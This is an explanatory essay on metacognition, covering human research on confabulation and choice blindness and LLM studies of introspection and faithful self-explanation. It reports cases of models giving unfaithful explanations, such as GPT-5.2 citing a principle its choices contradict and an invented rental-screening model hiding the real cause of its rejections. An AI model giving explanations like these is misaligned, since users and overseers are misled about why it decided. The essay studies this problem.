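# Metacognition in AI systems: whether machines can model and explain their own cognition to people

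## What metacognition is, and what explaining one's own thinking requires

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People use it when they doubt a memory or decide to check a sum. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have asked whether artificial systems have anything like it. Most of their work concerns large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now take advice from these systems on medical and legal matters, and a user who doubts an answer can ask the system why it gave that answer. The system will nearly always give a well-written explanation, but it is much harder to find out whether that explanation is true.

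### Monitoring and control

John Flavell, the developmental psychologist who brought the term into use, described metacognition in 1979 as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. This covers both what a person knows about her own mind in general (she forgets names unless she writes them down) and what she feels during a task, such as the impression that an argument has stopped making sense.

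Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave metacognition a structure that most later work has kept. They divide thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as reading a textbook. The meta-level holds a model of the object level, which is updated as the task proceeds. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. They compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as the listening end and control as the speaking end.

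When a student reaches the end of a paragraph and notices that she has not absorbed it, she is monitoring her own thinking. When she then rereads the paragraph more slowly, she is exercising control. Nelson and Narens describe exam study similarly. The learner sets a standard of mastery, judges how well she knows an item, and keeps studying it until she judges that she has met the standard.

Monitoring can occur without control. Nelson and Narens give the example of a spy, who has information about a system but no power over it. Monitoring can also be wrong, which leads to mistakes in control. In one of their experiments, people told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall remembered 49 percent of the items on the test that followed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes one source of such errors. People rely on ease of processing because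 it often does accompany a correct memory, but in hurried reasoning the same feeling of ease creates an illusion of being right.

Nelson and Narens proposed treating people's reports about their own minds as data that need explaining, an approach that carries over well to machines. An astronomer may look through a telescope and believe what he sees, but a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to learn where its image is good and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens wanted to study self-reports the way the specialist studies the telescope. They added that even a distorted report deserves attention, because the person may act on it.

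AI researchers have come to use the word "metacognition" more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found that they often apply it to any arrangement in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. But a model can correct its own draft as it would a stranger's, without assessing anything about its own processing. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the same questions about every finding: what exactly does the model monitor, how do we know, and does the result change what the model does next?

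### How a language model produces an answer

Asking those questions of a language model requires a rough picture of what goes on inside it. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, several thousand in a large model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes some information from the lists of earlier tokens into each token's list, a step called attention, and then transforms the result with a further calculation.

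Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". At the bottom of the stack, the list for the last word represents little more than the word "is". Dozens of layers later, it also carries information from "capital" and "France". A final step converts the list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

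Activations, or hidden states, are the numbers that the layers compute as the model processes a text. They change with the text, while the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Individual activations have no labels, and as far as anyone can tell, a concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many of them.

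Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer because each written token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. For example, a model can write down a subtotal and add it later. But much of what the model's layers compute for each token is never written down, so the chain of thought may or may not show what determined the answer.

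Experimenters have two common ways of changing a model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, which alters its weights, so the change lasts. For example, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned models on a decision task that gave them new preferences, then tested whether the models could report those preferences. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a pattern to the activations while the model runs. Experimenters can find the pattern for a concept by running the model on texts that feature the concept and texts that lack it, then taking the difference in activations.

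The technique is called concept injection when it is used to test whether a model can report the added pattern. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, injected the pattern for text in capital letters and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The method is useful because the experimenter knows which pattern was added and can check the model's report against it.

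### Four things a system might report

The question of whether a model can describe its own thinking covers several abilities. A system might report how confident it is, how it tends to behave, what state it is currently in, or what caused a particular answer. Each kind of report needs a different kind of check.

| Report | A question that asks for it | What to check the reply against |
|---|---|---|
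| Confidence | How likely is it that your answer is right? | How often answers given with that confidence are right |
| Dispositions | Do you tend to prefer the cautious option? | The model's choices over many cases |
| Present internal state | Is anything unusual going on in your processing? | Activations that the experimenter has measured or altered |
| Cause of an answer | Why did you turn down this application? | What happens to the answer when the supposed cause changes |

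None of these presupposes that the system is conscious. Van Duijn and colleagues count metacognition among the capacities that can in principle exist without any experience, so we can discuss it without settling whether machines are conscious.

Success in one row of the table does not guarantee success in another. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of eight models, compared runs in which the experimenters had intervened on a model's internals with sham runs in which they had not. The answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not distinguish the two kinds of run, but its stated confidence in those answers did, though weakly. Given one run of each kind, the confidence would rank them correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only this model showed the effect clearly, on 190 scored reports. That is enough to establish that stated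 confidence can carry information about an intervention that the answers lack, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

The same thing happens in people, on a smaller scale. Nelson and Narens distinguish a learner's judgement of how hard an item will be to learn, her judgement of how well she has learned it, and her feeling that she knows something she can't currently recall. The three judgements did not correlate highly, and Nelson and Narens suggest that they may monitor somewhat different aspects of memory.

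Even a single row covers more than one thing to measure. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, separate the confidence a model states in words from the confidence implied by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The second usually distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better. On dispositions, *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews a finding that models' descriptions of their own personalities are stable and human-like but do not match their behaviour, so a model that describes itself the same way every time may still be wrong.

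### Plausible and faithful explanations

The last row of the table matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received. A self-explanation is a system's account of why it produced an output, however the system arrived at that account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standards by which researchers judge self-explanations. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems, or how closely it resembles human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

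Neither standard implies the other. A model may get a diagnosis wrong but explain faithfully how it got there, which helps the doctor see the mistake. Or it may offer excellent reasons that had no part in the decision. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A page of technical terms may persuade a patient, while a doctor would spot an invented fact in it. According to two studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong, so an explanation can make an error harder to catch.

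In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved, again choosing the option that killed the men. If the stated principle had determined its choice, the model would have gone straight on both times.

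Confabulation is inventing an explanation without meaning to deceive. People do it often and with confidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) grants that some of what looks like introspection in current models is confabulation, and notes that models can misdescribe how they carry out calculations.

This could happen because a model writes its explanation by the same token-by-token procedure it uses for everything else, and its training text is full of people giving reasons for decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, which seems hasty because attention allows later tokens to draw on activations from earlier positions, including those where the answer took shape. Information about the cause could therefore reach the explanation, but the model's design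 does not guarantee that the explanation uses it.

A report can be true without being introspective. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. This influence must be internal, which excludes a model that infers something is off by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, something like "my answer was a guess", rather than from translating the state directly into words.

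Faithfulness is a weaker requirement than this. An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause, even if the model inferred that cause as an outsider would, from general knowledge of how such decisions are usually made. That would be enough for many purposes. But a model that explains itself this way will tend to be right when its processing was ordinary and wrong when something unusual determined the answer, which is when a user most needs the explanation.

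### The counterfactual test

Researchers have no set of explanations known to be true to compare with a model's own. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty and, like most work, judges faithfulness from the model's behaviour. The basic tool is the counterfactual test, in which researchers change one feature of the input, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes.

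In an invented example, a housing association uses a model to sort rental applications. One file contains the sentence "The applicant moved here from abroad two years ago." The model rejects the application and explains that the income is too low for the rent. The association runs the same file thirty times and gets thirty rejections, each with an explanation about income or savings. When it deletes the sentence about the move and runs the file another thirty times, the model accepts the applicant in 27 runs. The sentence affected the decision, but none of the explanations mentioned it.

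Income may still have played a part. Perhaps the model rejects people who have both a low income and a recent move, and the explanation left out half of the cause. To find out, the association can put the sentence back and raise the income in the file. If the rejections continue, income had little or no effect on the decision, and the explanation was a confabulation. If the model now accepts the applicant, the explanation was incomplete.

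The reruns are needed because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers, and one changed answer may be luck. Mayne and colleagues took a single output for each version of the car dilemma, so the difference between those two answers could in principle be chance, although they saw Claude Opus 4.5 behave similarly on the same dilemma. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a related objection, that models can react to trivial changes in wording, even the loss of a comma. To test for this, the association should delete a different sentence of about the same length, such as one about viewing times, and check that the rejections don't change.

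The test is harder to interpret when deleting a sentence doesn't change the model's output. If the file also gives the applicant's previous address in another country, the model can get the same fact from that, and deleting one sentence will have no effect even though the fact was decisive. Models also fall back on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which models kept labelling the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed sentiment. They see this partly as a weakness of the method, but accept that it is also evidence against any explanation that credited those words.

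An explanation must also do more than mention the right factor. "I took the patient's age into account" is compatible with almost any use of age. Mayne and colleagues therefore require a faithful explanation to help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. They take their comparison cases from real data, such as records of patients who differ in one or two respects, to avoid artificial edits.

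All these versions of the test vary the input. A preference that fine-tuning has left in the weights is not stored as a sentence that researchers can delete, so to test whether it caused an answer, they have to intervene on the activations or the weights.

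## Why people's explanations of their own behaviour often miss its causes

Psychologists were using counterfactual tests on people long before language models existed. They usually give one version of a situation to one group and a slightly different version to another, because a person put through the same decision twice would remember the first time. They compare what the groups do, then ask the participants what influenced them.

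In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic collection of experiments on how people explain their behaviour, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people explain themselves by working out what would be a plausible cause. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this is right. Recent evidence suggests that people know a good deal about what they weighed in a deliberate choice, but much less about influences they had no reason to suspect.

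### The stocking study and its companions

In the best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no, and most seemed to find the question absurd.

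The researchers found the position effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people through the smell of the garments. It also appeared when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. The researchers were not sure why it occurs, but guessed that shoppers have a habit of holding off on the first things they see.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming the first detergent that came to mind. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name the brand Tide. Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter suggested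 that the pairs might have influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have affected.

People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

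Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports, so this selection probably biased the results less than one might fear. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### How participants compared with outside observers

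Because a correct explanation may be only a lucky guess, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports about themselves with the predictions of outsiders.

In the most detailed comparison, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader would later meet. Because each fact was true for some readers and not for others, the researchers could calculate how much it changed the readers' judgements. They also asked the readers how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file heard a short description of each fact and estimated how it would affect their own judgement.

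The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
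| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers' accounts resembled the observers' guesses for every judgement. Both groups were right about intelligence, presumably because people share clear ideas about its signs. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little to do with what had influenced them, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups drew on the same common beliefs. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This tests for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outsider lacks.

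The test is good, but this application of it is weak because each correlation rests on only five facts and on averages across people. Suppose one reader is strongly swayed by good looks, another is indifferent to them, and both know this about themselves. Averaging their reports would hide the knowledge that an outsider could not have.

### Where the reasons come from

If people can't observe the mental processes behind their behaviour, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson start with an example from memory. Someone asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once but usually can't say how he found it, because the search left no trace he can describe. They think judging and choosing are similar, except that people readily explain why they judged or chose as they did.

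These answers come from what Nisbett and Wilson call causal theories, beliefs about what usually causes what. Some are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others are assumptions that people pick up from their culture or, less often, from watching their own habits. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Nobody mentions a pair of stockings' place on the table when explaining why they preferred it, because place doesn't sound like a reason in the way that the quality of the fabric does.

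An old experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows how people can credit a plausible cause instead of the real one. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

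Much of this feels like introspection. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people confuse the contents of their minds with the processes that produce them. People know many private things, such as what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They may also remember an intermediate step. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees. The image may have helped him, but it does not explain where it came from or how he got from it to the solution. People also rarely find out in everyday life that an explanation is false. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps well during a bad week, he can decide that he was exhausted.

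### Cases in which the experimenter knows the cause

Comparing groups can't establish that any one person's explanation was false. Someone who picked the stockings on the right might have picked that pair wherever it was placed. To show that a person's explanation is false, researchers need to know what caused that person's act.

In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described experiments with people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. The researchers could give information to one hemisphere and largely keep it from the other by briefly flashing a picture on one side of the visual field.

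Researchers showed P.S., a teenage split-brain patient, a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, to match the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, to match the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had seen the shovel but not the snow, so he explained the choice without reference to the snow.

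Gazzaniga later called the system responsible for this "the interpreter" and suggested that everyone has one. The shovel case is strong evidence that a person can sincerely invent a reason, because the experimenters controlled what each hemisphere saw, but it is much weaker evidence about how often healthy people do so. Few split-brain patients have taken part in such tests, and fewer still have a right hemisphere that can follow instructions as well as P.S.'s could. A patient whose speaking hemisphere has no access to a cause also has to guess at it, so the guess doesn't show what people with intact brains do.

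*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that used a card magician's trick to get healthy people to explain choices they had not made. Each of the 120 participants saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

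In 354 such trials, participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 (13 percent). Even when they had unlimited time and the faces were clearly different, they noticed no more than 27 percent of the switches. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure for all trials to at most 26 percent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

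Independent raters who did not know which choices had been switched found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and switched ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so their explanations could not have described the original choice. Others mentioned something that was true only of the face they had really picked, such as a smile, so part of the original reason had survived. Many answers were too general to classify either way.

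Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented the method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) as a way to continue a line of work that was constantly cited but had no experimental programme. The method has since produced similar results with sounds, textures, tastes, smells, and moral and political opinions. The main dispute is whether participants noticed the switch and kept quiet, a possibility the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised in 2006. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out that people were simply afraid to speak up.

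*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) suggests that people can detect that their choice has been switched even when they don't say so in interviews. In two experiments at the University of Tübingen, 64 people chose between photographs on a screen, and on 8 of the 30 trials the computer showed them the picture they had rejected. The researchers measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised or aroused, and found that they widened on switched trials whether or not the person reported a switch. After hearing about the trick, participants also identified switches that they had not mentioned at the time.

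This is good evidence that people sometimes detect a switch without reporting it. It doesn't show that the participants were fully aware of every switch, because a wider pupil shows only that something unexpected registered in the nervous system, which could happen without the person knowing what was wrong. Some comparisons also had data from as few as 11 people, and telling participants about the switches before testing their memory may have encouraged them to remember noticing. Still, the finding changes how to read the explanations, because someone who knows she has the wrong picture and politely invents a reason to avoid embarrassment isn't confabulating.

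People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they reached those outcomes through an incorrect action. People seem to judge whether an outcome is theirs partly by the movement that led to it, not only by remembering what they preferred.

### Knowing oneself as one knows other people

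The philosopher Peter Carruthers built a general theory on evidence of this kind in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people learn about their own thoughts with the same ability they use to work out what others are thinking, which works by interpreting sensory information. People judge others' thoughts from their words, actions and circumstances, and judge their own from the same kinds of evidence plus bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech.

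Carruthers accepts that people can be aware of a pain or a mental image, but he thinks they can know about their judgements, intentions and decisions only by interpretation. A woman who hears herself think "I'll take the job" still has to interpret whether the sentence expresses a decision or she is trying out how a decision would feel. The interpretation is so quick and usually so easy that she doesn't notice making it. This explains why confabulating feels the same as reporting truthfully, because the person is interpreting in both cases, with better or worse evidence.

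Others, including Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, hold that people have a separate, direct method for detecting their own mental states and fall back on interpretation when asked about causes. On that view, confabulation shows only how people answer questions that are too hard for the direct method. Carruthers replies that a single method explains the facts more simply, and that if there were two, people should sometimes be able to tell which one they were using. The reply has some force, but people are often poor at telling where a belief came from, so their not noticing two methods is not strong evidence that only one exists.

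People's sense of having direct insight into their own motives is unreliable, a problem Emily Pronin calls the introspection illusion. People judge their own motives by looking inward and other people's by their behaviour, so a manager who finds no prejudice in his thoughts concludes that his hiring was fair, whatever his record shows. In experiments, even after reading detailed reports of what others had been thinking, people treated those reports as less reliable than their own.

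People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write a step-by-step explanation, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that people overestimated their understanding of devices much more than their knowledge of capital cities or film plots. Their experiments did not ask about people's own minds. But if people can wrongly feel that they understand a zip, their feeling that they understand their own decisions is weak evidence that they do. They also can't check their explanation of a decision by taking it apart, as they could with a zip.

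### What giving reasons is for

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others, rather than to describe causes. This would explain why people spend so much time giving reasons that are often poor descriptions of causes. A man who says he left a party early because he had work in the morning is telling his hosts that he did not mean to be rude, and letting them know what to expect from him in future. His explanation serves these purposes if they find it acceptable, even if work was not what caused him to leave.

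This account predicts that people will be less critical of their own reasons than of other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in 2016 with a version of the choice-blindness trick. They had people solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of the participants who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument.

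Nicholas Shea and colleagues give a different social explanation in a 2014 paper on metacognition shared between people. They distinguish monitoring that guides a person's behaviour without her noticing from monitoring that she can put into words, and suggest that the second kind helps people act together. For example, two hunters who both glimpse an animal can better decide where to aim if each says how sure he is. Similarly, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues found in 2010 that pairs of people who could discuss what they had seen on a screen made better decisions together than either did alone, provided that their eyesight for the task was about equally good.

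Of these two functions, coordination depends more on accuracy, because a hunter who always claims to be certain will soon mislead his partner. A justification works if other people accept it, and a false reason may be accepted more readily than the true one. This may partly explain why people can be reasonably good at stating their confidence and much worse at naming a cause, although neither theory has been tested directly against the alternatives on this point.

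### The evidence that people do know

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental "process" that people supposedly can't observe. If every accurate report counts as a lucky guess, and every private fact a person does know counts as content rather than process, no result could refute the theory. Smith and Miller also argued that the statistical tests used in the job-applicant experiment were inappropriate. When they reanalysed the data, they found evidence that participants did have access to what had influenced them.

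Critics also objected that each participant sees only one version of the situation. The experimenter discovers an effect by comparing the participant's group with another group that she knows nothing about, and then asks her whether the effect occurred. Even if she were perfectly aware of her own thinking, she might not be able to answer, because the question is about what she would have done in circumstances she never met. A shopper may correctly report that the last stockings felt smoother to her, but she can't know that they would have felt rougher at the other end of the table.

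*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar complaint in philosophical terms. It argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, whereas the stocking study tested people's knowledge of what caused that process. People can be wrong about the causes without being wrong about the process. The distinction seems right, and it counters some overblown conclusions about introspection. But it is little help to someone who asks "why did you reject me?", because that question is about causes.

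In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon asked when people's reports of their own thinking can be trusted. They held that people can report information they attended to and still have in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 aloud can say "four times thirty-six, one hundred and forty-four" as she works, and an observer can check her words against her speed and her mistakes. A report given immediately afterwards can also be accurate, because she still remembers the steps. Errors become likely when time has passed, when she never attended to the relevant information, or when she is asked for a reason and has to work one out.

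Later evidence supports their distinction between describing thoughts and explaining them. In a 2011 review of 94 studies, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best found that thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people performed a task, but that asking them to explain themselves did. Explaining a preference can also make people worse at reporting it. Wilson and colleagues asked people to rate a set of puzzles, and had some participants first write down why they liked or disliked each one. Those participants' ratings were much worse than the others' at predicting which puzzles they then spent time on.

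Better questioning may help people describe how they made a choice. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided participants back through what they had looked at and felt, without asking for their reasons. Participants detected 80 percent of the switches on those choices, compared with at most 26 percent in the original study. But the interview also made people dwell on the face they had picked, so they may have detected more switches because they remembered it better, without any new insight into how they had decided.

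The strongest recent evidence comes from experiments that avoid the old problem of comparing groups. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, including size, kitchen and nearby traffic. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each attribute. For example, someone who keeps choosing the larger home, even when it has a bad kitchen and a busy road, is giving a lot of weight to size. The researchers then asked participants how much each attribute had mattered and compared each person's answers with the estimates for that person.

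The correlation, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Some people, especially in the home studies, had relied on a single attribute, which made a perfect correlation easy to achieve. Without them, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

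Morris and colleagues also asked about shortcuts, such as counting which home was better on more attributes without considering by how much. Participants were less accurate about these. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Many people therefore knew which attributes they cared about without knowing exactly how they had combined them.

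Observers then took the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and received a bonus for describing her decision process accurately. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, even without a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This reverses the earlier result, even though these observers had far more information than the earlier ones, who had only a short description.

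The comparison shows that people had information about their own choices that the observers lacked, but not where that information came from. A participant might be remembering that she has always hated small rooms rather than introspecting on the choice she has just made. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this, but experience with renting homes or watching films did not predict accuracy, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age, race and other respects. These findings make prior self-knowledge a less likely explanation but do not rule it out. Carruthers could also accept the whole result, because the participant had feelings and inner speech to interpret while deciding, and the observer did not.

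The experiment also made self-knowledge easier in some ways than it usually is when people rent a home. The researchers set out the attributes in a table and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The result still surprised specialists. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior professors were further off than graduate students.

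A harder test uses influences that people would not normally count as reasons. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 727 people did tasks that induce 11 well-known biases. These included the halo effect, in which liking a person makes his unrelated qualities seem better, and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Participants then reported whether and how each bias had affected them. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, which shows some awareness of the biases but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

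### Which self-reports hold up

Wilson conceded in 2002 that his 1977 claims had gone too far. People report most accurately on thoughts or sensations they have just attended to, such as the steps of a sum. When they choose deliberately between options, they can also report quite accurately how much they cared about the visible features, because the real causes of the choice are also the things they would think to mention.

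Reports are much less reliable about causes that don't look like reasons, such as the order in which someone saw the options or the presence of other people. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that bystanders were less likely to help a person in distress when there were other witnesses, but persistently denied that the others had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to also overlook things that did not happen as causes, such as a new acquaintance's failure to smile. Reports should be even less reliable after a delay, since people forget what was there and fill the gaps with the usual explanations for such behaviour.

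If someone who has just chosen a flat says she cared more about the rent than the kitchen, a listener can therefore believe her, within limits. The listener has much less reason to trust her if she says it made no difference which flat she saw last. Her confidence and her reputation for self-awareness don't help the listener judge whether she is right. In the choice-blindness experiment, people sounded as certain about choices they had not made as about those they had. In the study of rented homes and films, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about their self-insight did not predict it.

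## The goal of machine metacognition and five views of how it could be met

Unlike a person, a computer program can keep a full record of its steps and look up the cause when someone asks for a reason, so AI researchers have long hoped that machines would explain themselves more reliably than people do. Some programs of the 1970s did, but language models work so differently that the old method no longer applies, and researchers disagree about what could replace it.

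### Why researchers want machines that monitor themselves

In *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, Anderson and Oates (2007) describe the field's general aim as working out what a designer could add to a system, and how the addition should relate to a component that does some of the system's thinking, so that the system works better in its environment. In a chess program, for example, the component might search for good moves, and the addition might judge when further searching is no longer worth the time.

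One possible benefit is catching errors. In Live Science's *Giving AI the ability to monitor its own thought process could help*, the computer scientist Ricky Sethi imagines a medical system that confidently suggests a diagnosis even though the patient's symptoms conflict. If the system monitored its own reasoning, it could detect the conflict and refer the case to a doctor.

Monitoring can also save effort. A system that can't tell easy problems from hard ones will spend too long on some and not long enough on others. Liu and colleagues give the example of agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent has to keep deciding whether to look something up, try a different approach or correct its earlier work, and each option takes effort.

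Metacognition also benefits the people who use the system. If a doctor knows that a system's confident answers are right nineteen times in twenty and its hesitant ones only half the time, she can decide which to check. If it sounds equally sure of everything, she has to check all of its answers or none. She, the patient, a regulator, or a developer trying to fix a fault may also want to know how the system reached a particular answer. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of asking models to report their beliefs, goals and thought processes, which would be much easier than analysing their internal workings.

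To catch an error or save effort, a system needs only a signal that changes what it does next, such as a number that triggers a second attempt when it falls below a threshold. The signal doesn't have to be in words. To let a person check a decision, the system must give a true account that the person can understand. A machine could therefore be good at regulating itself but useless at explaining itself, or vice versa.

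### McCarthy's proposal

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, said that a thermostat has beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He thought the main thing machines lacked was beliefs about their beliefs. A program would need these to reason about what it didn't know and where it could find out.

*Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) defines a program's consciousness of itself as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. The definition covers what the program knows and leaves open whether it feels anything. McCarthy's practical reason for wanting such programs was that a robot will often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from memory and must look elsewhere. For example, a household robot asked whether the neighbours are in should recognise that thinking harder won't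 help and go and knock on their door.

McCarthy also wanted programs to keep track of where their beliefs came from and answer questions such as "Why don't I believe this?" He did not want them to copy people, because he regarded many features of human self-awareness as faults and thought machines could have useful forms of self-knowledge that people lack.

McCarthy's proposal assumed that a machine's beliefs would be sentences in a logical language, and he drafted parts of such a language in which a robot could state facts about its own mind. A belief about a belief would then be another sentence, which the program could reason about as it would about anything else. In a revised summary from 2002, he acknowledged that programs with much of this ability did not yet exist.

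### How MYCIN explained its advice

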